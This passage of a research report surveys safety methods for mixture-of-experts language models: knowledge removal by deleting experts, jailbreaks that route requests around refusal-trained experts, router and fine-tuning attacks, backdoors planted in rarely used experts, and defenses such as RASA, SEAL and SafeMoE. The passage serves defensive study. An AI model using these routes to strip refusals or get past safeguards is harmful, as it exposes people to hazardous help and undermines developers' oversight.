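| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 85.0 → 84.1 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 77.4 |
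| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 74.3 → 71.9 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 59.2 |

A medical student using the public version of Qwen3.5 would therefore notice a much bigger loss than you would expect from the overall score. On Gemma, RMU alone did about as much damage to these subjects as REX (60.4% compared with 59.8%). On Intern-S2 it did far less, with a biology and health score of 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX. Jin and colleagues take the Intern-S2 result as a sign that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions while related knowledge stays in the model. That may be true, but the related knowledge is mostly harmless, and a developer would normally want to keep it.

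Li and colleagues' early method had the same problem. It largely preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly lowered them in virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes existing methods of this kind for pushing hidden states without regard to which features they contain.

Some damage extended to unrelated subjects. In the cybersecurity test on Gemma, the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%, so the ability was mostly intact, but a model released before fine-tuning would be much worse at arithmetic problems.

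REX requires modest extra training. For biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, moving the knowledge took 164 million tokens of target text and 109 million of general text. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 54,000 times as much text as those two amounts combined. Moving cybersecurity knowledge took 12 million tokens or fewer. The cleanup took one more pass through the biology text for biology, or up to 13.6 million tokens of cybersecurity text for cybersecurity. Most developers would do the final fine-tuning anyway.

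The full version also has 3% more routed experts on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and 6% more on Gemma. The developer must do all later training on this version and keep the deleted experts secure. Anyone who obtained them could put them back into the public base model, which is how the researchers restored Qwen3.5's biology score to 80.8%.

### Fine-tuning by someone without the deleted experts

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, and they won't have the deleted experts. In the closest test of this, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public base model directly. Its biology scores rose to 63.0% on Qwen3.5, 64.6% on Intern-S2 and 55.7% on Gemma. These scores are still well below those of RMU alone, but they are a much weaker result than 42.8%, and the fine-tuning was not an attempt to restore the knowledge.

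Jin and colleagues didn't report a test of deliberate relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes the public model on hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues ran such tests on SGTM, and Roland and colleagues ran them on GRAM. A determined attacker would probably recover more from REX than ordinary fine-tuning did, but we don't know how much more or how much data it would take. Jin and colleagues also didn't try to extract the knowledge with adversarial prompts.

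A later model from the same laboratory, described in *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar pattern. It uses one set of 16 added experts per layer for both biology and cybersecurity, and moving the knowledge took only about 67 million tokens of training.

| Stage | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.6 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| Public version | 36.2 | 29.5 | 78.9 |
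| After fine-tuning with the added experts | 40.8 | 32.5 | 80.2 |
| After fine-tuning without them | 64.0 | 41.8 | 80.7 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 81.7 | 47.2 | 82.4 |

Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. But it does suggest that a developer wouldn't need a separate set of experts for every hazardous subject.

Zheng and colleagues then put the full model through a round of safety training and deleted the added experts again. The biology score rose slightly, to 43.7%. If each round added a few points, the knowledge could return over many rounds. The researchers say they plan to study longer sequences of updates.

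### What a WMDP score can and can't show

The questions in WMDP stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. Specialists in each field wrote them to cover steps leading toward or close to dangerous work, and Li and colleagues removed those that experts considered sensitive. According to *ICCU* (2026), the benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't claim that a model with a high score is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. The test also can't measure how well a model would help someone whose laboratory procedure had failed.

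Some of the cybersecurity questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the researchers judged that 20 questions in a sample of 128 tested no dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its original accuracy of 58% on these 20 would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

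The ideal score is therefore nearer 30% than 25%. Before fine-tuning, the public versions of all three REX models scored below 30% on cybersecurity, which suggests that they had also lost some harmless knowledge. The drop in their computer science scores also suggests this.

The target text may not match the questions well either. *SHRED* (2026) took words of at least seven letters from each correct answer and looked for them in the text that WMDP provides for unlearning. It found at least one for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. When a method trained on this text lowers the cybersecurity score nearly to chance, it has probably affected more than the facts in the text.

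A score near 25% also doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model can't use it to pick an answer. Li and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to read the right answer from their unlearned models' hidden states, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also attacked an unlearned model with automatically generated prompts, and after 2,500 steps it still produced gibberish. Those tests used their early method, not RMU. But RMU also brings scores close to guessing. Jin and colleagues' RMU models recovered, which suggests that hidden states can become unreadable while most of the knowledge remains in the parameters.

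## Uneven safety training and attacks on the router

Most developers leave hazardous knowledge in a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. In an MoE model, an expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so this training can affect experts unevenly, a problem that dense models don't have.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse plain requests for malware, and in one layer the router sends those requests to experts A and B. If someone wraps the same request in a story, the hidden states may change enough that the router selects C and D instead, which the refusal training never updated. The training did update attention and any shared experts, so the model may still refuse, but its refusal now depends partly on which experts the router selects.

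*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called an alignment shortcut. When a developer trains all of a model's parameters to refuse, the router can learn to send unsafe requests to experts that already refuse. The loss falls and the model passes its safety tests, but the experts behind the harmful answers don't change. A new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) may then reach those experts. The same shortcut can occur in unlearning, as the SEUF and GRIP experiments showed.

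### Testing for the shortcut

If safety training works by rerouting, restoring the old routing should undo it. Liang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE with three kinds of jailbreak: disguising the text of a request, framing the request as fiction, and arguing for it persuasively. They recorded which experts the original model used while processing each prompt, then forced the safety-trained models to use the same experts. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model rated harmless. RASA is the researchers' own method.

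| Jailbreak | Original model | Training all parameters | Same, with the old routing | RASA | RASA, with the old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Fiction | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Training all the parameters made the model's refusals depend on its new routing. But about a quarter to a half of the improvement remained when the old routing was restored, so training had changed more than the router.

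The test doesn't prove that the router was avoiding faulty experts. Training all the parameters changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA did, so forcing the old routing back disrupted the fully trained model much more. That model also still used the experts that Liang and colleagues consider faulty 82% to 85% as often as the original model did, so it didn't bypass them completely.

The fully trained models also performed poorly. In the paper's results, the OLMoE versions refused 72% to 100% of harmless requests, and one scored about 0% on MMLU and 1% on school mathematics. No developer would release such a model, so it is uncertain how often the shortcut appears after more careful safety training.

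### How RASA repairs experts

RASA, short for Routing-Aware Safety Alignment, trains the experts and the router separately:

1. The developer collects pairs of prompts. Each pair has a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers.
2. RASA compares how often each expert runs on the two versions and selects the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer that most favor the jailbreaks.
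3. With the router frozen, the developer trains only these experts to refuse the jailbreak versions.
4. With all experts frozen, the developer trains the router to treat the jailbreak versions more like the plain ones.

Step 2 ranks experts by the difference between the two rates, as REX does with hazardous and general text.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

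$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p is the router's average weights on the plain requests, and q is its average weights on the jailbreaks. Suppose plain requests split a layer's weight 50/50 between two experts, while jailbreaks split it 80/20. The divergence is 0.22. If training brings the jailbreak split to 60/40, the divergence falls to 0.02.

After three rounds of this on all three kinds of jailbreak, the percentages of harmless responses changed as follows. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests the model wrongly refused.

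| Model | Disguised text | Fiction | Persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 47 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 24 → 98 | 17 → 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 9 → 100 | 5 → 24 |

After RASA, at least 97% of Mixtral's responses were harmless. Scores on general tests mostly held steady in all three models. Liang and colleagues compared RASA with SteerMoE, which suppresses suspect experts while the model runs, and SafeMoE, a fine-tuning method covered below. No score rose by more than four points with SteerMoE or eight with SafeMoE.

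The near-perfect scores come from training on the same kinds of jailbreak as in the test. When the researchers trained Qwen only on persuasion, it gave harmless responses to 0% of disguised requests and 6% of fictional ones, about the same as before training. Conversations with several turns are harder still. Against an automated attacker that adapts during the conversation, OLMoE gave harmless responses 20% of the time after RASA, and 45% to 55% of the time after a version of RASA designed for conversations.

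### Whether RASA finds the right experts

RASA repaired OLMoE by training only selected experts. Returning those experts to their original parameters cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut them only to 92%. Restoring random experts was bound to undo less, because RASA had trained only the selected ones, so the gap is weak evidence that the selected experts matter, though Liang and colleagues take it as proof. Copying just the repaired experts into the original model provides better evidence, since it raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

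Training randomly chosen experts worked just as well against the jailbreak used in training as training the experts RASA selected, but the resulting models refused harmless requests 22 to 72 percentage points more often. A developer can apparently teach refusal to almost any group of experts, and the choice mainly affects how severe the side effects are.

The location of the selected experts also depends on how you average. When RASA ranks experts on one batch of prompts at a time, as it does in training, 86% to 96% of its choices in OLMoE fall in the first four of 16 layers. When experts are instead ranked by their average over all batches, the top ones are spread almost evenly through the model. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) likewise concludes that refusal is distributed unevenly across a model, with no single mechanism behind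 it.

### SEAL: training the experts that always run

*SEAL* (Shared Expert ALignment; Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) puts the safety training in shared experts, which avoids having to choose among routed experts. Shared experts process every token and therefore learn from every training example.

The researchers first checked that shared experts are involved in safety by looking for neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Such neurons were 63% to 89% as common in shared experts as in routed ones, depending on the model.

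SEAL adds LoRA adapters to the shared experts and freezes everything else, so it trains at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model has. The training data are 41,251 prompts, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. The loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on preferred answers:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_0(y_s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_u)}{\pi_0(y_u)}\right]\right)$$

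Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give an answer, yₛ and yᵤ are the safe and unsafe answers, and β is 0.1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models give the same probabilities, so the loss is 0.69. If the safe answer becomes twice as likely and the unsafe one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after SEAL. For malicious fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on 300 harmful examples before testing it. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

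| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Malicious fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

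SEAL works well against plain requests but much less well against the other two. A stricter version, SEAL++, discourages changes to neurons that already contribute to safety. Its results were mostly similar, but it cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5 after malicious fine-tuning to 33.8%.

Average general ability fell by no more than 1.4 points, even with SEAL++, but scores on some individual benchmarks changed more. SEAL raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 8.4 points. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell by 2.8 points in both Qwen models.

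Meng and colleagues also compared training shared experts with training routed ones on Qwen1.5-MoE. After they trained the shared experts, 13.1% of plain harmful requests succeeded, compared with 22.2% after they trained three routed experts with about the same number of trainable parameters. Training both lowered the rate to 8.2%, but 61.8% of jailbreaks then succeeded, compared with 56.5% after training the shared experts alone.

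The 4.8% attack success rate that Meng and colleagues report comes from training shared and routed experts together. Their abstract attributes it to combining SEAL with router-level defenses, but they leave tests of that combination to future work.

SEAL can also backfire. When the researchers disabled safety-related neurons in Qwen3.5's routed experts, 13.2% of plain harmful requests succeeded with SEAL and 5.9% without it. For jailbreaks, the rates were 49.1% and 38.2%. Qwen3.5's shared expert has 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5-MoE's, and the researchers suspect that most of the model's safety behavior depends on routed experts. They suggest checking whether this is true of a new model before using SEAL on it.

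RASA and SEAL are hard to compare because no model appears in both sets of experiments. SEAL requires shared experts, which OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral don't have. The evidence for the alignment shortcut comes only from those three models, so it may not apply to designs such as DeepSeek's, where shared experts are trained on every refusal.

### SafeMoE: keeping routes stable during fine-tuning

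Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer has finished safety training. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that fine-tuning changes how the router handles harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. As they trained three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, routing on harmful requests drifted further from the original and harmful answers became more common.

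That correlation isn't strong evidence of a cause, because both quantities would tend to grow with more training. The results of SafeMoE, the paper's defense, are more convincing. SafeMoE periodically interrupts fine-tuning to train the model on 100 harmful instructions, using the same KL divergence as RASA to pull the router's weights back toward their original values.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMoE on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 62% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 5% with SafeMoE. The model summarized about equally well either way, and SafeMoE added 2% to the training time. In a harsher test with only harmful examples, SafeMoE cut harmful answers from 84% to 7% in gpt-oss-20b and from 79% to 3% in Llama 4 Scout.

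SafeMoE also worked when fine-tuning could change every parameter in OLMoE, reducing harmful answers from 58% to 2%. This suggests that stable routing protects refusals even while the experts change. But the penalty can also adjust the rest of the model, so stable routing may not explain the whole drop.

SafeMoE works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes the penalty, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights from training them without the penalty.

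### Running fewer experts to save time

The company that serves a model can weaken its refusals without changing any parameters. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied running MoE models with fewer experts per token than in training, a common way to speed them up. With about two-thirds of the usual experts, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0% of harmful requests under a jailbreak that told it not to refuse, up from 46.6%. The rate rose 9.5 points for OLMoE and 6.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

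The other six models showed no significant increase at this setting, and two became safer. Human reviewers confirmed a smaller increase of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE but found no clear increase on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Part of the explanation is how models weight their experts. In the earlier four-expert example, if a model keeps the original softmax values, dropping B cuts the routed experts' total weight from 0.88 to 0.64, so they contribute less to the layer's output. A model that rescales its weights would give A the full weight of 1. All five models that don't rescale became significantly less safe when they ran few enough experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3 became significantly less safe, and only at a setting where its accuracy collapsed.

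Most of the change happens while the model reads the prompt and chooses its first word. The researchers' fix, SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. SafeStart kept the change in harmful answers between −0.6 and +1.3 points on the three affected models. It also preserved at least 85% of the gain in generation speed when the model handled 8 or 32 requests at once. SafeStart is less reliable against jailbreaks that dictate how the answer begins.

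### What attackers need access to

Liang and colleagues cite work showing that manipulating a few routers can turn refusals into harmful answers. This attack requires control over the model's internals as it runs. Meng and colleagues describe research that planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input, in a rarely used expert. To do this, an attacker must be able to train the model before other people use it. Meng and colleagues also cite a study in which the pattern of selected experts leaked private user text through timing. That attack requires observing the timing but not access to the weights.

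Outsiders can manipulate routers or disable neurons only if a model's weights are open or stolen. The same is true of an attack that Liang and colleagues designed to get around RASA's repairs. On OLMoE, it succeeded 12% of the time against RASA, compared with 60% after training all the parameters and 85% on the original model. Backdoors mainly endanger people who download a model from a source they can't trust.

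Closed models share the other weaknesses. Anyone can type a jailbreak, and a customer of a fine-tuning service can weaken refusals by accident. If a provider runs fewer experts, the change affects every user of the service, whether or not they know about it.

It is mostly an advantage for a closed model's refusals to be concentrated in a few experts, because only the developer can edit its weights. RASA can repair a small share of the experts and leave the rest alone. If the weights are open, the concentration also makes it easier for anyone to remove the refusals, with fewer changes and less damage to the model's other abilities.

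Spreading refusals more widely wouldn't protect an open model very well either. In the SEAL experiments, the four original models complied with 53% to 94% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on just 300 harmful examples. Concentrated safety training can also be fairly robust. When Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in DeepSeekMoE's shared experts, 21.1% of plain harmful requests succeeded with SEAL, compared with 60.3% without it. They didn't test an attacker who knew exactly how SEAL's parameters were chosen and trained.

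Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the model, wherever the refusals are concentrated, so anyone who removes the refusals can access that knowledge. REX tries to address this problem.

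## Whether developers have reason to train removable experts

Developers chose MoE designs to save compute, and some researchers hope that the same designs could let them delete hazardous knowledge at little extra cost. A company would then get some safety from a decision it had already made for commercial reasons. For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. Deployed models already contain experts.
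2. Making the experts removable costs little.
3. Removal gives developers something they would pay for.
4. The separation survives post-training and suits the systems that run the model.
5. No cheaper method does the same job.

### What developers have and what they would have to add

Many leading open-weight models and some closed ones contain experts. But deleting ordinary experts doesn't remove a subject cleanly, which is why REX adds new ones. An MoE developer already has software that spreads hundreds of experts over many GPUs and runs a few per token, so the engineering needed to add eight more per layer is fairly easy, but the developer still has to create the removable experts.

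The measured losses in performance are modest. EMO scored about one point below a standard MoE model, GRAM did about as well on general children's stories as a dense model trained with 6% less compute, and REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by about five points. Separating more subjects may not reduce performance much further. When Roland and colleagues divided the same amount of story data into 20 removable topics instead of 4, GRAM's compute ratio on general stories stayed at around 0.88, although deletion became slightly less effective.

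However, the largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and EMO has 14 billion. A leading developer would have to risk a far more expensive pretraining run on results from models of that size. REX avoids that risk because it starts from a finished model.

### How Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos

Removable experts are supposed to let a developer sell a restricted version and a fuller version of the same model, which Anthropic already does. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos was the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted.

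Their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public model therefore contains everything that vetted users get. With its safeguards off, the model wrote full working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials.

For cybersecurity, the safeguards work as follows:

1. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
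2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block them.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Its users still get some help with cybersecurity, but only as much as an older model could give.

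Vetted biologists can apply for Mythos through one program and security professionals through another. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three access tiers for security work, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and offer "reduced blocking classifiers". Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for the next versions, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes as one underlying model with different safeguards.

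### How OpenAI restricts cyber capabilities

OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved defenders more access in two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further to develop exploits and refuse less often.

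OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login system. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the guardrails barely changed the completion rate for these requests because Sol itself refused nearly all of them.

The further training did more to remove refusals than to add knowledge. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on another exploit test, but much of the ability was evidently already in the public model.

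GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because OpenAI considers it capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse as Astra's main protections. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user is flagged as high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so the model can be more or less cautious with the same weights.

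OpenAI released Astra first to selected organizations in the Daybreak program and then to paying users, but initially limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorized vulnerability research.

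| Public version | Version for vetted users | Main difference | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Classifiers that block requests | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol through Daybreak Blue | System-level guardrails | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training, fewer refusals | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astra through Daybreak Blue | Limits on advanced cyber work | Not stated |
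| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | Further training | No |

Neither company mentions deleted experts or masked gradients in these accounts of its safeguards, and Anthropic has said separately that it hasn't used GRAM in any production model. Some leading developer may still remove experts from a released model, and these statements don't explain why the two companies use other methods.

### What removal could add

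Both companies' safeguards have drawbacks that removal might reduce, such as delay. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned broad access to Mythos for February 2026 but took four more months to strengthen its protections. A company that could delete the dangerous ability might release a model sooner, although it would need time to check that the deletion had worked.

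Safeguards also interfere with harmless work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards, which it had deliberately made cautious, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. By that measure, filtering requests can reduce performance as much as some methods for removing experts do.

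The best argument for removal is that it doesn't depend on recognizing a bad request. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, but not impossible, to jailbreak Fable 5.1's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, though its classifiers might have caught some of those. If the knowledge were gone, a jailbroken model couldn't help much. Roland and colleagues argue that restricting what a model can do gives stronger assurance than classifying requests or steering behavior.

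Removing experts could also limit what other developers can copy through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Amodei said he worries less about distillation's commercial effects than about a copy that has dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Distillation can't copy abilities the original model lacks, whereas a classifier has to catch every answer that would help teach them.

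Classifiers can draw much finer distinctions than deletion can. Fable 5.1 lets people look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine. Both tasks require much the same understanding of software, so deletion is unlikely to prevent one and still permit the other. Anthropic also relaxed its rules on defensive work between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out less than three months apart. A developer who had separated cybersecurity knowledge from the rest of the model during pretraining couldn't change the boundary nearly as quickly.

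Filtering is also becoming less disruptive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. If this trend continues, closed developers will gain less from removing experts just to avoid false alarms.

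Developers would still need to do some monitoring after removing an expert. OpenAI checks Astra's tool use for unauthorized actions, which it says takes significant compute. It would need these checks even if the model had no cybersecurity expert, since an agent can delete files or spend money without hacking anything.

It is also uncertain whether removal would work on the abilities these companies restrict. The multiple-choice scores for REX and the prediction errors for GRAM don't measure how removal would affect a model's ability to write an exploit over hundreds of steps, which also takes general skill in programming and reasoning. Removal may work better for biology, because detailed facts about particular pathogens are easier to separate from general ability.

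### Fitting removal into training and serving

Most of the evidence on removal comes from models that have not had the long post-training that commercial models go through. GRAM has not been tested at that stage, and a single round of fine-tuning weakened REX's removal of biology knowledge. Training on harder programming tasks could also teach the remaining experts skills useful for hacking, even without any mention of attacks in the training data.

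Serving a model with removable experts looks easier. A closed developer could keep one copy of the model and keep the router from choosing the hazardous experts for ordinary users. Identical tokens from a vetted user and an ordinary one could then go to different experts, even in the same batch.

The alternative is to run separate models. In the GRAM tests with five versions, filtering required storing about five times as many parameters as the baseline. Roland and colleagues point out that separate models are inefficient when some of them have few users. The problem is worse for MoE models, which need many simultaneous requests to use their GPUs well. But OpenAI already offers GPT-5.6-Cyber as a separate model, so it evidently accepts the inefficiency for at least one group of customers.

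Blocking experts while the model runs gives less protection than deleting them, because the hazardous knowledge remains on the company's servers. A software error could make it available to the wrong users, and someone who stole the full set of weights would get it too.

### Filtering and adapters as substitutes

A closed developer that can't accept the risks of classifiers could instead filter hazardous material out of the training data, then train a more capable version for vetted users. But Anthropic vets users separately for cybersecurity and life sciences, so a customer could have access to neither, either one, or both. Offering all four combinations through filtering alone would take four pretraining runs, while a model with two removable modules would take one.

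LoRA adapters weaken this argument. The developer could pretrain one filtered model and then train a small adapter for each of the two subjects. Adapters did about as well as GRAM in most tests. Fully fine-tuning a separate copy for each subject also gave similar results, but the developer has to serve several complete models.

GRAM has an advantage when several subjects are active at once, which would matter to a customer approved for both cybersecurity and biology. It also has an advantage when labels are missing, which would matter to almost any developer. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether either advantage would persist in larger models or with more dual-use data.

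### When the weights are public

Once people can download a model's weights, its developer can't inspect their requests or have a weaker model answer them. Users can also train away the model's refusals. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

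Open-weight developers therefore need removal more than closed ones do, and Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before releasing a model. But a developer that plans to publish only one version doesn't need a removable module, because it can filter the training data instead of training, storing and protecting a hazardous part that nobody will use.

Removable experts would suit a company that publishes a reduced model and sells access to a fuller one. With a method like REX, they could also help a developer that has already trained a model on hazardous material and doesn't want to repeat pretraining. However, people who fine-tuned the public version would probably recover some of that knowledge.

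Removing experts mostly benefits people who might otherwise be harmed, while the developer bears most of the disadvantages. If its model loses several points on biology tests and a competitor's doesn't, many users will prefer the competitor's. Safety alone may therefore be a weak commercial reason to remove experts unless customers or governments require their removal.

### Saving memory and withdrawing data

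Saving memory is a more direct commercial reason to make experts modular. Min argues that as MoE models grow, they are becoming harder to use and fine-tune without heavy infrastructure. Small operators would gain the most from running only some of the experts, because a large provider receives requests on every subject and has to keep nearly all its experts loaded.

Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, also hope modular models will become easier to update, though they don't yet know how to change one module without disrupting the rest. Updating a single module could save developers money if knowledge in one area went out of date faster than in others.

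Neither use requires that deleting an expert fully remove its knowledge, so a developer could succeed commercially with EMO's approach without knowing whether deleting the biology experts removes dangerous biological knowledge. Testing this would take little extra work once the modular model existed, so memory savings could at least give developers a reason to build the model, which is the difficult part of the research.

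Data owners need strict removal, and some may refuse to share valuable data without it. That gives developers a commercial reason to adopt a design like FlexOlmo's, but withdrawing one owner's data doesn't remove the model's knowledge of a subject that other sources also cover.
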